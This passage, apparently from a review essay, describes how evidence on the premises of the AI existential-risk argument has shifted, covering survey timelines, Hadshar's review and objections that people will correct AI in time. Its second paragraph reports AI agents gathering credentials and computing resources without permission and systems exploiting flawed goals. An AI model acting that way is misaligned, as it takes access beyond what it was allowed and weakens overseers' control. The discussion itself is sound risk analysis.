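Doubt about the capability premise has probably fallen the most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date by which researchers gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Wallace's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of sufficiently advanced systems by 2070 would be hard to defend now that a general system can complete about 40 per cent of a broad set of freelance projects. The argument with critics such as Kapoor and colleagues is now mostly about how fast organisations will adopt AI.

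*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) assessed each part of the argument and found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flawed goals, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Even among the six existential risk researchers Hadshar interviewed, most thought the case for power-seeking was at least somewhat speculative. Since then, OpenAI's agents have gathered credentials and computing resources without permission, so the dispute is now more about how far a system would take such behaviour than about whether it happens.

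Doubts that correction will fail have lasted longer. Aschenbrenner's objection in 2021 relied on people correcting problems with AI, as did the superforecasters' in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses three popular objections. One, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people will have opportunities to step in before AI becomes uncontrollable. Another, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, could be correct even if all six premises were true.

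The evidence for these shifts is indirect, because it comes from different people answering different questions. Nobody seems to have asked the same group about the six premises twice. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report would be an obvious group to ask again, since their earlier estimates are public and several of the events they were guessing about have now happened.
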